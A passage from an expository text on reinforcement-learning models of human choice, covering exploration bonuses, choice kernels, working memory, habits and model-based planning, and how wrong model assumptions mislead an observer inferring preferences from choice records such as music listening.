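Information is useful only if there are later choices to use it in. Participants were more likely to choose the machine they had seen only once when they had six choices left than when they had one. With six left, they picked it half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. This is directed exploration, which appears in the fitted model as a larger information bonus. The bonus increased for 25 of the 30 participants, and the average increase was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the increases. Their choices also depended less on the payoffs they had seen when six choices were left, which is random exploration. The fitted noise increased for 28 of the 30.

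An optimal player would also give the less familiar machine a bonus in the longer games, though a smaller one than participants did, and would add no noise. An observer that ignored the bonus would be wrong by about 8 points in these games, enough to reverse the ranking of machines 4 points apart.

The games with one choice serve as a baseline. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that some people like or dislike ambiguous options in general, and that comparing the two game lengths controls for this tendency. A music service rarely has such a baseline, but it might get one from listeners who know their subscription ends tonight, since they have little reason to explore.

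Samuel Gershman separated the two kinds of exploration in 2018 with a different design. Each machine is labelled "safe", meaning it always pays the same amount, or "risky", meaning its payoffs vary. If only one machine is risky, a bonus should shift choices towards it. If both are risky, Thompson sampling should make choices less sensitive to the difference in value than if both are safe. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras repeated the experiment in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration* with 116 people, who played 30 games of ten choices each. Both effects appeared (F = 40.5 for the shift and 71.7 for the sensitivity), and neither manipulation significantly changed the other measure.

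Their model comparison scored how well each model predicted choices using a pseudo-R², where higher numbers mean a better fit. The difference in value alone scored 0.245. Adding relative uncertainty, which represents the bonus, raised this to 0.317, and adding a Thompson-sampling term as well raised it to 0.332. The Thompson term alone scored only 0.075. So an observer can predict choices considerably better by adding a bonus to a value-based rule, but shouldn't model people as pure Thompson samplers.

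Other studies support the distinction. Fan, Gershman and Phelps, in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found a similar mixture of strategies in two studies with 985 people in total. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, magnetic stimulation of one area at the front of the brain changed directed exploration but not random exploration. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, replicated both effects of the horizon task with 65 people. The average change was 0.86 standard deviations in how often people chose the less familiar machine and 0.99 in how often they chose the lower-paying one.

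### Exploration doesn't carry over well between tasks

These are average effects, but an observer usually wants to know how much one particular person explores. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested whether a person's score in one task predicts how she behaves in another. They gave people the horizon task, a two-armed bandit and a "restless" bandit, whose four payoffs drift constantly, and 175 participants repeated all three six weeks later. The directed-exploration scores had a reliability of 0.30 in the horizon task and 0.51 in each of the others, where 1 would mean that the differences between people had stayed the same. The horizon task's figure is low partly because the task uses difference scores, which tend to be unreliable. Random exploration appears in that task as lower sensitivity to value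 in the longer games, and participants showed this effect on average in the first session but not in the second.

Agreement was worse across tasks. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and restless bandits, and the horizon task's scores correlated with the others at only 0.12 and 0.17. In the restless bandit, the average bonus was negative, so people avoided the options they were unsure about. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* hypothesizes that working out what to explore is demanding, and that people may avoid uncertain options when it becomes too complex.

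Witte and colleagues found a common factor for directed exploration across the tasks after simplifying the models, so people may still have a general tendency to explore. But the results show that an observer can't measure someone's bonus in a short laboratory game and use it to interpret her music choices. The observer should estimate b from the record itself and allow for negative values. If the record is too short, it can average over several values of b, which at least keeps it from being confident about an option that someone has only just discovered.

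### Repetition and asymmetric learning

People also repeat choices that haven't paid off. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* describes participants who kept choosing an avatar that rarely reacted positively to them. An observer whose model has no choice kernel would have to conclude that they valued the avatar's rare positive reactions very highly or barely learned from rejection.

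The second explanation is the asymmetric learning of the previous section, in which people learn more from good news than from bad. It is easy to confuse with a tendency to repeat choices. Suppose a listener has estimates of 0.5 for both genres, a single learning rate of 0.3 and β = 3. She also tends to repeat her last choice, with φ = 0.45 and τ = 1. She plays a jazz record. If the record is worth 1, her estimate for jazz rises to 0.65, and the log odds that she plays jazz again are 3 × 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.9. If it is worth 0, her estimate falls to 0.35, and the log odds are 3 × (−0.15) + 0.45 = 0.

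A model without a kernel can produce log odds of 0.9 after good news and 0 after bad news only through learning, so it needs a learning rate of 0.6 for good news and 0 for bad news. A person who learns equally from both therefore looks as if she ignores bad news. Conversely, an asymmetric learner with rates of 0.6 and 0 would look like someone with a single rate of 0.3 and a habit of repeating her choices.

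Kentaro Katahira had shown in simulations that fitting the wrong model produces such false asymmetry. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this and also found the reverse error. Fitting a model with a kernel and equal learning rates indicated a tendency to repeat choices in simulated learners that had none. A hybrid model with both a kernel and two learning rates recovered the true pattern in each case.

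They then ran an online experiment with 143 people in each of two conditions. In one, participants saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and in the other they saw both outcomes. Without a kernel, the model showed a clear bias towards good or confirming news in both conditions. A kernel limited to the last choice reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A kernel that covered several past choices left no significant bias in either condition (p = 0.59 and 0.36). This matters for earlier findings because Palminteri and colleagues had controlled for repetition with the shorter kernel. But the asymmetry isn't always an artefact, since it survived the hybrid model in one of the two published data sets that Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed.

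Showing people both outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Someone who discounts evidence against her choice will repeat that choice, just as a kernel would make her do. In this condition, comparing the models' fit couldn't identify the hybrid model even when the data came from that model with a confirmation bias, although its parameter estimates were still accurate.

The formulas suggest two better tests. The first uses two options that always give the same reward. Unequal learning rates then have no lasting effect, so an asymmetric learner should end up choosing each option half the time. With φ = 1.5, the value in Sugawara and Katahira's simulations, and τ = 1, a learner with a kernel would repeat her last choice 82% of the time. The second test is to interrupt a streak. If a jazz listener spends a week choosing folk for a friend, her trace for jazz fades, but an inflated estimate of jazz's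 value remains unless she also forgets. An asymmetric learner should then go back to jazz sooner than a learner with a kernel.

The two explanations lead to different inferred rewards. Suppose half of all jazz records are worth 0 and the other half all have the same positive value, while a folk record is always worth 0.5. After a long run of jazz, a listener with β = 2 chooses jazz again with probability 0.73.

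- An observer that assumes plain softmax and equal learning rates infers that jazz is worth 0.5 more than folk on average.
- One that assumes learning rates of 0.3 for good news and 0.1 for bad infers that she overestimates jazz, and that it is really worth only 0.17 more.
- One that assumes a kernel with φ = 1 infers that the two genres are worth the same to her.

The last two readings differ more if she gets stuck on folk instead. Because the reward from folk is constant, overestimating it can't explain any of her attachment to folk under the asymmetric model. The observer needs the kernel to treat her streak as repetition. An observer that doesn't know which explanation is right should start with the hybrid model.

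### When β should change

People's choices often become more consistent as they learn. Some of this happens even with a fixed β, because a delta-rule learner's estimates start out equal and move apart. But β may also change. In the horizon task, Wilson and colleagues found that decision noise was higher when more choices remained and fell as the longer games went on.

Ignoring such a change distorts the inferred reward. For example, a Thompson-sampling listener who always values jazz at 0.2 more than folk chooses jazz 68% of the time when her beliefs about both genres have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 92% of the time once the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.1. An observer that assumes softmax with β fixed at 5 will infer that the difference in value grew from 0.15 to 0.49, even though it stayed at 0.2 and she only became more confident.

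Letting β vary freely from choice to choice isn't the answer. A free β could account for any change in consistency, so the record would reveal almost nothing about the size of her preferences. The observer should tie β to something it can calculate, such as the number of choices so far or her remaining uncertainty. One simple form is βₜ = β₀tᶜ, where t counts her choices and c is the only extra parameter. The full model of Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras does something similar, since the weight it gives to a difference in value is

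w₁ + w₂ / √(σ²(jazz) + σ²(folk))

and so increases as she becomes more certain. Estimating both weights for one person is difficult. When Witte and colleagues fitted this kind of model to simulated choices, the two traded off strongly, with a correlation of −0.79. For a single listener it is probably better to keep only one of them.

An apparent change in β can also suggest that the choice rule lacks something else. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, 60 people learned which of 12 figures they should press a button for. They appeared to tell the figures apart better in blocks without feedback, as if β had risen. But a model with a separate β for these blocks fitted worse than one with a single β. The best model kept β fixed and assumed people were less inclined to press the button for any figure without feedback.

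Wang and Wilson tested how much apparent noise has a cause that the model leaves out. Without telling participants, they repeated games with the same opening plays and outcomes. If the noise were pure chance, a person's free choices in the two versions of a game would be independent once the model had accounted for value and information. The choices matched more often than independence would predict, and Wang and Wilson estimate that at least 14% of the variability was a consistent response to what people had seen. An observer should therefore try adding a bonus, a kernel or a response bias before letting β change. A changing β is easiest to justify when the record starts with the person's first encounter with the options, or when the observer knows how many choices the person has left.

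## Allowing for working memory and habit

The update rules so far reduce everything a person has experienced with an option to a running estimate. People can also remember what happened last time. A guest who tries the wrong light switch in a friend's kitchen remembers that it did nothing, at least until she has tried a dozen others, rather than lowering her estimate of that switch by 30%. Psychologists call this working memory. It holds a few items exactly and loses them quickly, so an observer whose model has only a learning rate will find that the same person learns fast in one setting and slowly in another.

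### Varying how much there is to remember

*How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?* (Collins and Frank, 2012) uses a task designed to separate memory from gradual learning. Participants see one image at a time, such as a cat, and press one of three keys. One key is correct for each image and always earns a point, while the other two never do. The number of images in a block, called the set size, ranges from two to six. With two images, at most two other trials come between one cat and the next, but with six images there can be ten.

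A delta-rule learner keeps a separate estimate for each image and key, so the number of other images and the wait should not affect what she learns about the cat. But both affected what the 79 participants learned. Collins and Frank could not reproduce the results with value learning alone, even when they gave each set size its own learner.

Later studies with the same task indicate how large the effect is. Senta, Bishop and Collins (2025), in *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems*, tested 164 people, who averaged 85% accuracy with two images and 75% with six. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025), set size and delay had clear effects early in a block but hardly any by the end. Memory therefore matters most when a person is new to a task, which is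 also when an observer most needs a model of learning.

The effects of a slower form of learning remain after working memory has faded. Senta and colleagues gave participants an unrelated task and then a surprise test without feedback. The participants still chose the correct key 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and their accuracy showed no significant trend with set size.

Leaving memory out of the model can also make a person's choices look random. In the same experiment, people with more physical symptoms of anxiety learned less well. This was linked to slower learning and faster forgetting in the model with a memory, but was attributed at least partly to noisy choices in nine out of ten models without one. An observer makes the same mistake if it infers a low β for a forgetful person.

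### A mixture of memory and slow learning

The usual model treats each choice as a weighted average of two policies:

P(a | s) = w × M(a | s) + (1 − w) × L(a | s)

M is the memory policy, L is the policy of a slow delta-rule learner, and the weight on memory is

w = ρ × min(1, K/n)

where n is the set size, K is the number of items that a person can hold in memory, and ρ is how much she relies on memory when everything fits. With ρ = 0.9 and K = 3, w is 0.9 for two images. For six images, it is 0.9 × 3/6 = 0.45.

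Both policies apply softmax to a table of numbers that start at 1/3, since one key in three is correct. The memory learns in one step, so a correct press sets its entry W to 1. On every trial that doesn't involve that entry, it fades back towards its starting value:

W ← W + φ(1/3 − W)

Here φ is the decay rate. Researchers add a lapse rate and fix β at a high value, such as 25, so that a fresh memory almost completely determines the choice.

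Suppose a person has pressed the correct key for the cat once. Her decay rate is 0.3 and her slow learning rate is 0.05. The table shows what happens when the cat next appears, ignoring lapses.

| | Two images, one trial in between | Six images, five trials in between |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on memory | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability correct from memory | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Probability correct from slow learning | 0.53 | 0.53 |
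| Probability correct overall | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Learning rate inferred without a memory | 0.22 | 0.09 |

A model without working memory needs two different learning rates to explain these choices, and both are too high. If the observer instead uses one fixed learning rate, it has to attribute the difference to the rewards, and will infer that being correct exceeded her expectations by 2.4 times as much in the small set as in the large one.

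Memory seems to matter in ordinary bandit tasks too. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a program that predicts how people choose among four options worth 1 to 100 points. In the program's simplified form, the latest reward replaces the value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. A high reward therefore encourages the person to repeat her choice once, but after that it makes the alternatives look better. An observer that assumes the delta rule could mistake the resulting switches for signs of disappointment.

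### Does the slow process learn values?

The mixture model still includes a delta-rule learner. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that the data don't support including one. She reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people in total, six from the original task and one from a version with unreliable feedback.

Her evidence comes from people's mistakes. Each image has two wrong keys, and someone who learns from bad outcomes should avoid the one they have tried more often. People did this when the set of images was small. With six images, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that set size. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, and people tended to repeat the error they had made more often.

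Mixtures of memory and value learning could not reproduce this, even if the value learner ignored errors altogether. With six images, memory still has some influence and steers people away from their past errors, so the slow process has to push them back. Collins therefore replaced the value learner with a habit H, which grows every time a person presses a key for an image, whether or not the press was correct:

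H ← H + α(1 − H)

The model with memory and habit had the best average score in all six datasets on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It also did best in the version with unreliable feedback, in which 34 people learned keys that were correct 92% or 77% of the time.

A habit like this can't find a good option by itself. In Collins's simulations of a two-armed bandit, a learner with only a habit performed at chance. When the learner could also remember the last outcome of each option, memory led it to choose the better one more often, and the habit then strengthened that choice. The habit's policy ended up closely resembling a value learner's. Habit and value learning are especially hard to tell apart in a task with only two options, because a person who avoids the wrong option has to choose the correct one.

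In the best-fitting version of the model, an error can strengthen a habit less than a correct press does. If H is 0.33, a correct press with an α of 0.1 raises it to 0.40, while an error with an α of 0.05 raises it to 0.37, so the habit still contains a little information about outcomes. H never falls for keys that a person stops pressing. Over a long record, H would approach 1 for every key she has pressed often, and the habit would stop favouring any of them. The choice kernel of the previous section avoids this problem because unchosen options fade, provided that the observer keeps a separate kernel for each situation.

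### Habits without values

Collins's habit process builds on *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019). In that paper's model, a situation triggers an action directly, without the person evaluating the outcome, and the habit becomes stronger whenever the person takes the action. This was a return to an older view of habits, which many computational models had instead treated as a product of value learning.

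Miller and colleagues show that this accounts for two standard signs of habit. The first is insensitivity to devaluation, where a rat that has pressed a lever for food many times may keep pressing after the food has lost its appeal. The second is insensitivity to contingency degradation, where the animal keeps pressing even though the food now comes just as often without a press. The model also explains why people in bandit tasks tend to repeat their choices.

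An observer cannot tell from the rat's lever presses whether it wants the food now. Likewise, a person who opens the same news app every morning may have stopped enjoying it months ago.

### Evidence for slow value learning

In the surprise test run by Senta and colleagues, scores did not fall significantly as set size grew, and the drop from learning to test was largest for the small sets. An account based only on memory and habit has trouble explaining this, because people had pressed the correct key more often in small sets, so their habits should have been stronger there and their test scores higher.

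One explanation from value learning is that a person who remembers the cat's key already expects the reward, so the slow process has little prediction error to learn from. Collins, Ciullo and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion from brain scans in *Working memory load strengthens reward prediction errors*, arguing that working memory interferes with the slower system's prediction errors. Collins also acknowledges that choices in later tests without feedback fit standard accounts of value learning.

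Drug studies provide weaker evidence. Westbrook and colleagues gave 100 people methylphenidate, which raises dopamine, and found that each earlier correct answer improved their accuracy more than on a placebo. They interpret this as faster value learning, but a habit would also grow with every correct answer. The drug increased the fitted learning rate only in people who produce dopamine quickly, and this increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

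Some researchers still model the slow process as value learning. *Neural decision dynamics underlying reinforcement learning and working memory* treats gradual improvement over repeated presentations as a sign of value learning, although Collins's simulations show that a habit guided by memory also improves gradually. In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli and colleagues take a middle position, in which repetition and reward both strengthen a habit.

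Collins also tested a model that combined working memory, habit and value learning. It fitted her data less well than the model with only memory and habit, but it did reproduce the pattern of errors, so she doesn't rule it out. Value learning may also contribute more in other tasks. Her results show that an observer shouldn't assume that a slow process tracks rewards, but they come from short blocks of key presses and don't show that people never learn values gradually.

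### Limits on policy complexity

People may also favour an action because they choose it often in other situations. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, explain this by a limit on how closely a person can tailor her choices to each situation. They measure policy complexity as the mutual information between situations and actions, which is how much knowing the situation helps predict her action. This complexity is zero if she behaves the same way in every situation.

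The best policy under such a limit is

P(a | s) ∝ exp[β Q(s, a) + log P(a)]

where P(a) is how often she takes the action across all situations. A lower β means a simpler policy.

Suppose a quarter of a listener's plays are in the morning, when folk is worth 0.5 more to her than jazz, and jazz is worth 0.25 more at all other times. With β = 2, the formula predicts that she plays folk 20% of the time overall, 40% in the morning and 13% otherwise. Her policy complexity is about 0.06 bits, compared with 0.81 bits if she always played the better genre. She plays mostly jazz even in the morning because she plays it so much at other times.

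An observer that assumes plain softmax will infer that jazz is worth 0.19 more than folk in the morning, which gets her preference backwards. It will also put the difference at other times at 0.94 instead of 0.25. The correction is easy if the record covers many situations, because the observer can count how often she chooses each genre and subtract the effect:

β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)] = log[P(a | s)/P(b | s)] − log[P(a)/P(b)]

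Lai and Gershman tested the theory with 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. Participants favoured keys they used often, especially when several images shared a correct key. Under time pressure, this preference grew stronger and their policies became simpler. The standard mixture of memory and value learning didn't explain these results. In Collins's datasets, however, adding a compression term neither improved the fit nor explained the errors. Lai and Gershman had designed their tasks to encourage compression, so the correction is probably most useful when one action suits many situations.

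### How much each choice counts

The observer can infer what a person wants only from the parts of her behaviour that respond to rewards. If her habits strengthen equally after good and bad outcomes, they depend only on her past choices. The observer can then use the same habits for every candidate reward function when it replays the record, but it still needs to model her working memory separately for each one.

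Suppose a listener's memory would lead her to play jazz with probability 0.9 if she prefers jazz and 0.1 if she prefers folk. Her habit would lead her to play it with probability h in either case. One jazz play then gives odds of

[0.9w + (1 − w)h] / [0.1w + (1 − w)h]

that she prefers jazz. If memory alone determined her choices, the odds would be 9 to 1.

| Habit's probability of jazz | Odds with w = 0.9 | Odds with w = 0.45 |
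|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 4.6 |

A choice that follows a strong habit provides little evidence, while one that goes against it provides much more, because the habit can't easily explain it. Leaving out the habit causes an error that grows quickly over a record of choices. If the probabilities stayed the same from play to play, five habitual jazz plays with w = 0.45 would give odds of 13 to 1, but an observer that left out the habit would get 59,000 to 1.

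The odds depend on what the slow process learns, which is disputed. If it learned values and made the same predictions as memory, each play would give odds of 9 to 1 for any w. An observer that considered the two accounts equally likely would get odds of 2.8 to 1 from one habitual play with w = 0.45.

Habits can still provide indirect evidence about preferences. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* describes them as behaviours that people repeat automatically because they were often rewarded in the past. If the record includes the choices that started a habit, the observer has already counted those choices and shouldn't count every repetition as new evidence. If the record starts after the habit formed, a strong habit suggests what the person used to like.

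The observer can't use Collins's test for habits, because it requires knowing which outcomes were errors. A listener who keeps playing an album may be doing so out of habit or because she loves it. A change in the outcome can help the observer tell which. Suppose a radio station switches from jazz to news, and she keeps tuning in for weeks even though she skips news everywhere else. Her earlier listening was then probably partly habit too. A slow value learner would also keep tuning in at first, but she would gradually stop as the disappointments added up.

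### Small and large sets in everyday data

Set size is the number of situations in which a person has to remember what to do, not the number of options in each. For example, a player who has just met two kinds of enemy in a game faces a set size of two. When the set is this small, she still remembers each outcome well when she makes her next choice, so a single bad result can change what she does, and we can infer a lot from her choices about how much she liked each outcome.

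A weekly supermarket shop is more like a large set, since a shopper may choose among dozens of kinds of product and not return to any of them for days. So is choosing from a large music library or the apps on a phone. In these cases the observer should put more weight on the slow process and expect routine, treating the fiftieth purchase of the same cereal as much weaker evidence of preference than the shopper's decision to try a different one.

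The formula for w doesn't extend directly to such records. In the laboratory, an image comes back within about a minute, while a shopper may have to remember a product for a week. Working memory can't last that long, but people remember some events for years, and a diner who gets sick from one bad oyster may never return to the restaurant. An observer should therefore estimate the weight on memory from the record. It can check how strongly a person's choices depend on the last outcome after short gaps and after long ones.

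Keeping a goal in mind also takes up memory. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) replaced points with abstract pictures and told participants before each trial which picture was the goal. The 54 participants learned less well with pictures than with points, and their learning got worse as the number of goal pictures rose from one to four. In a second experiment, 51 people learned better when a single feature, such as colour, identified all the goals than when they had to combine three features. A shopper who has just started checking labels for salt, sugar and fibre may therefore be slow to learn which products suit her. An observer that assumes her usual learning rate would conclude that she doesn't care much about her diet.

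## Tasks with several steps

When an outcome lies several steps away, a learner has to find out where each choice leads as well as what she likes. Suppose a gallery visitor has learned that the left corridor leads through a red room to a coffee stand, and the right corridor through a blue room to a tea stand. Coffee is worth 1 to her and tea 0, so she goes left. Psychologists have proposed three accounts of what she has stored in memory, and an observer that assumes the wrong one can conclude that she prefers tea.

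### Three ways to value a first step

A model-free learner stores one value for each action and updates it with the temporal-difference rules described earlier. After enough visits, Q(left) is 1 and Q(right) is 0, even if she doesn't know why left is better.

A model-based learner stores a map instead. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability, in her view, that action a in state s leads to state s′. Whenever she takes the action and arrives in s′, she updates the map by a delta rule with its own learning rate η:

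T(s′ | s, a) ← T(s′ | s, a) + η[1 − T(s′ | s, a)]

T(x | s, a) ← (1 − η)T(x | s, a) for every other state x

She also keeps an estimate R̂(s′) of the reward in each state, and works out the value of an action when she has to choose:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R̂(s′) + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

The successor representation falls between the two. The learner stores M(s, j), the number of times she expects to be in state j after starting from s, with later visits discounted. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains, the value of a state is then a simple sum:

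V(s) = Σ M(s, j) R̂(j)

After each move from s to s′, she updates her predictions for every state j:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + α[1(j = s) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

Here 1(j = s) is 1 if j is the state she has just left and 0 otherwise. This is the TD(0) rule with visits in place of rewards. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers had mostly assumed this one-step version without testing it. But people seem to use eligibility traces here too.

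### Changing the rewards or the route

The three learners behave alike until something changes beyond the corridors. Suppose the visitor enters the red and blue rooms by a side door and finds that the coffee is now terrible and the tea excellent. A model-free learner will still go left next time, because she hasn't walked down either corridor since the change. A model-based learner will go right. A learner with a successor representation will also go right, because she still predicts that left leads to coffee but now gives coffee a low value.

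Suppose instead that the drinks are as good as ever but the two stands have swapped places. The model-based learner goes right again, but the learner with a successor representation goes left because her stored prediction still links the left corridor with coffee.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people on both kinds of change. In the first experiment, 58 participants played 20 games in which they watched three-step sequences of images that ended in a reward. After participants had learned which first image led to the larger reward, the researchers showed them only the second and third steps. In some games the final rewards had swapped, and in others the links from the second step to the third had swapped. Either change should have reversed participants' preference between the first images.

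Participants changed their preferences more when the rewards were swapped than when the links were (p < 0.01). But they did adjust to swapped links, and took longer to answer in those games. The stronger response to swapped rewards rules out a purely model-based learner, and the adjustment to swapped links rules out a learner who has only a successor representation. A mixture of model-based and model-free learning doesn't fit either, since it would respond equally to both changes. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favour a mixture of planning and stored predictions.

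People might learn about links more slowly than about rewards, and *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a model-based learner of this kind. The second experiment by Momennejad and colleagues addresses this objection. Participants chose their way through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a change in the rewards made a different door in the second room the best one. They had to relearn only the rewards, but their stored predictions from the first room were still based on choosing the old door. The successor representation therefore predicts that this change will be as hard to adjust to as a new link. The researchers report that both experiments supported their account.

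An observer can easily misread such a person. If the stands have swapped and the visitor still goes left, an observer that assumes she plans will infer that she has come to prefer tea.

### The two-step task

Most evidence on how people combine stored values with planning comes from a task that Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). On each of 201 trials, 17 participants first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen the remaining 30%. On the second screen they chose between two more options, each of which paid money with a probability that drifted slowly between 25% and 75%. The researchers told participants that each character had a usual screen, but not which one.

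A model-free learner with λ = 1 repeats her first choice more often after a reward, whichever screen it led to. A model-based learner does so only if the reward came from the screen that choice usually leads to. If it came from the other screen, she should switch, because the other character leads there more often.

Participants did some of both. A reward made them more likely to repeat the first choice overall (p < 10⁻⁸), and this effect depended on whether the screen was the usual one (p < 0.00005). They also tended to repeat themselves regardless of reward, as a choice kernel would predict. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that mixes the two kinds of value:

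Q(a) = w × Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(a)

The median w was 0.39, so model-free values had somewhat more influence than model-based ones, but the middle half of the participants ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a later study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports an average of 0.63. In that study's simulations, the estimates of w correlated at 0.82 with the true values, so the fitting procedure works reasonably well when the learner really does combine model-based and model-free values.

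The weight w may also depend on the situation. Daw and colleagues kept the payoffs drifting partly to hold it steady, and Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) argue in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide how people divide control between the model-based and model-free systems. A high w could reflect either planning or a successor representation, because the links between the task's steps never change.

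### What a switch means after a surprise

The choice of model matters most to an observer when a rare transition occurs. Suppose a music service offers two mixes. Morning plays folk 70% of the time and jazz 30%, and Evening does the reverse. A listener who knows this opens Morning and hears jazz, the less likely genre. The next day she opens Evening. The observer wants to infer whether she likes jazz.

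If she is model-free, she probably doesn't like jazz. The jazz changed only the value of the mix she had opened, and her switch suggests that this value fell. If she is model-based, she probably does like jazz, since Evening is the better place to find it.

Suppose jazz is worth either 1 or −1 to her, all her values start at 0, and α = 0.5 and β = 5, close to the medians Daw and colleagues estimated. If she likes jazz and is a model-free learner, she now values Morning at 0.5 and Evening at 0. If she is instead a model-based learner, she values jazz itself at 0.5, which makes Morning worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and Evening 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

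| Assumed weight on planning, w | Probability of switching if she likes jazz | Probability of switching if she dislikes jazz | Odds from one switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model-free) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 12 to 1 that she dislikes it |
| 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 3.1 to 1 that she dislikes it |
| 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.3 to 1 that she dislikes it |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 (model-based) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 that she likes it |

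The same switch supports opposite conclusions depending on whether w is above or below about 0.71, and near that value it provides no evidence. Most of the plausible range for w lies around that value.

After an ordinary play, both models imply the same taste. If she opens Evening, hears jazz as usual and then turns to Morning, the odds that she dislikes jazz are 12 to 1 under the model-free assumption and 2.7 to 1 under the model-based one. So an observer with a long record can learn her taste mainly from ordinary plays and then use the surprising ones to estimate w. This doesn't work for outcomes that people mostly reach by accident. If someone finds a bakery because her bus took a diversion, and then starts taking the tram that passes it every day, an observer who assumes she is a model-free learner would think she hated the bakery.

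### Mistaken maps

The weight w is disputed. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence. An early report of the work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes 45 participants in two versions of the task. One version used a story about a magic carpet to explain the rare transitions, and the other used a story about a spaceship. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* also used thorough instructions of this kind, with a tutorial, a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials before the task began.

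Hare and Feher da Silva argue that people in the earlier studies may have been planning with a wrong map. Suppose the listener thinks a surprise means the two mixes have swapped contents. After hearing jazz on Morning, she expects more of it there. If she likes jazz, she will stay with probability 0.73. She is planning, but a researcher who assumes she has the right map will count her choice as model-free. Their preprint, *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task*, reports that many participants did misunderstand the task in important ways, and concludes that a simple split between the two kinds of learning can't explain their behaviour.

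*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), by the same two researchers, shows that the opposite mistake is also possible, because under some designs a purely model-free learner produces the pattern that usually identifies planning. An observer should therefore compare how well complete models of the learner fit the whole record, and not rely on how often the learner repeats a choice after a reward.

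These results don't justify assuming that people plan well in everyday life. Music services don't quiz their users on how the mixes work, so many users probably misunderstand them as badly as the participants with brief instructions misunderstood the task.

### Maps that are still growing

A newcomer's map is incomplete and may also be wrong, which can change what a switch implies about her preferences even if she plans perfectly. Suppose the listener has never used the service and expects each mix to play jazz half the time. She opens Morning and hears jazz. With η = 0.5, she now expects jazz 75% of the time from Morning and still 50% from Evening. If she likes jazz, Morning is worth 0.375 to her and Evening 0.25, so she will probably stay. If she switches, the odds are 1.9 to 1 that she dislikes jazz.

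Early in the record, therefore, a model-based learner's choices mean the same thing as a model-free learner's. To her, the jazz on Morning wasn't a rare event, because she didn't yet know what was usual. As she learns the true probabilities, the same switch gradually comes to mean the opposite. An observer that assumes she knew those probabilities from the start will misread her first choices, even if it correctly assumes that she plans.

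The remedy adds little computation if the observer can see where each action led. Her map doesn't depend on how much she enjoyed each outcome, so the observer can compute it once and use it for every candidate reward function. The observer still has to assume or estimate what she believed at the start and how fast she learns.

### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

If the observer doesn't know the learner's beliefs, it can explain the same choices with different combinations of beliefs and tastes. Suppose two listeners place no value on folk. One expects jazz from the Evening mix 90% of the time and values jazz at 0.5, while the other expects jazz 45% of the time and values it at 1. Both value the mix at 0.45, so the observer can't tell them apart by their choices of that mix.

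*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers a person's preferences and beliefs together. The simulated person walks through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two donut shops. From her path alone, the observer computes a joint probability distribution over how much she likes each place, what she believed at the start, how noisy her choices are and how strongly she discounts the future. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule during the walk, for example if she gets close enough to see that the noodle shop has closed. But she knows her own tastes from the start, so the model doesn't cover someone who has yet to find out that she likes noodles.

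In one example, a woman takes a long route to the café, past a noodle shop that is closed that day. If she thought the shop was open, the detour suggests that she wanted noodles. If she knew it was closed, the detour isn't evidence about whether she wanted noodles, and she may have been avoiding the donut shop on the shorter route.

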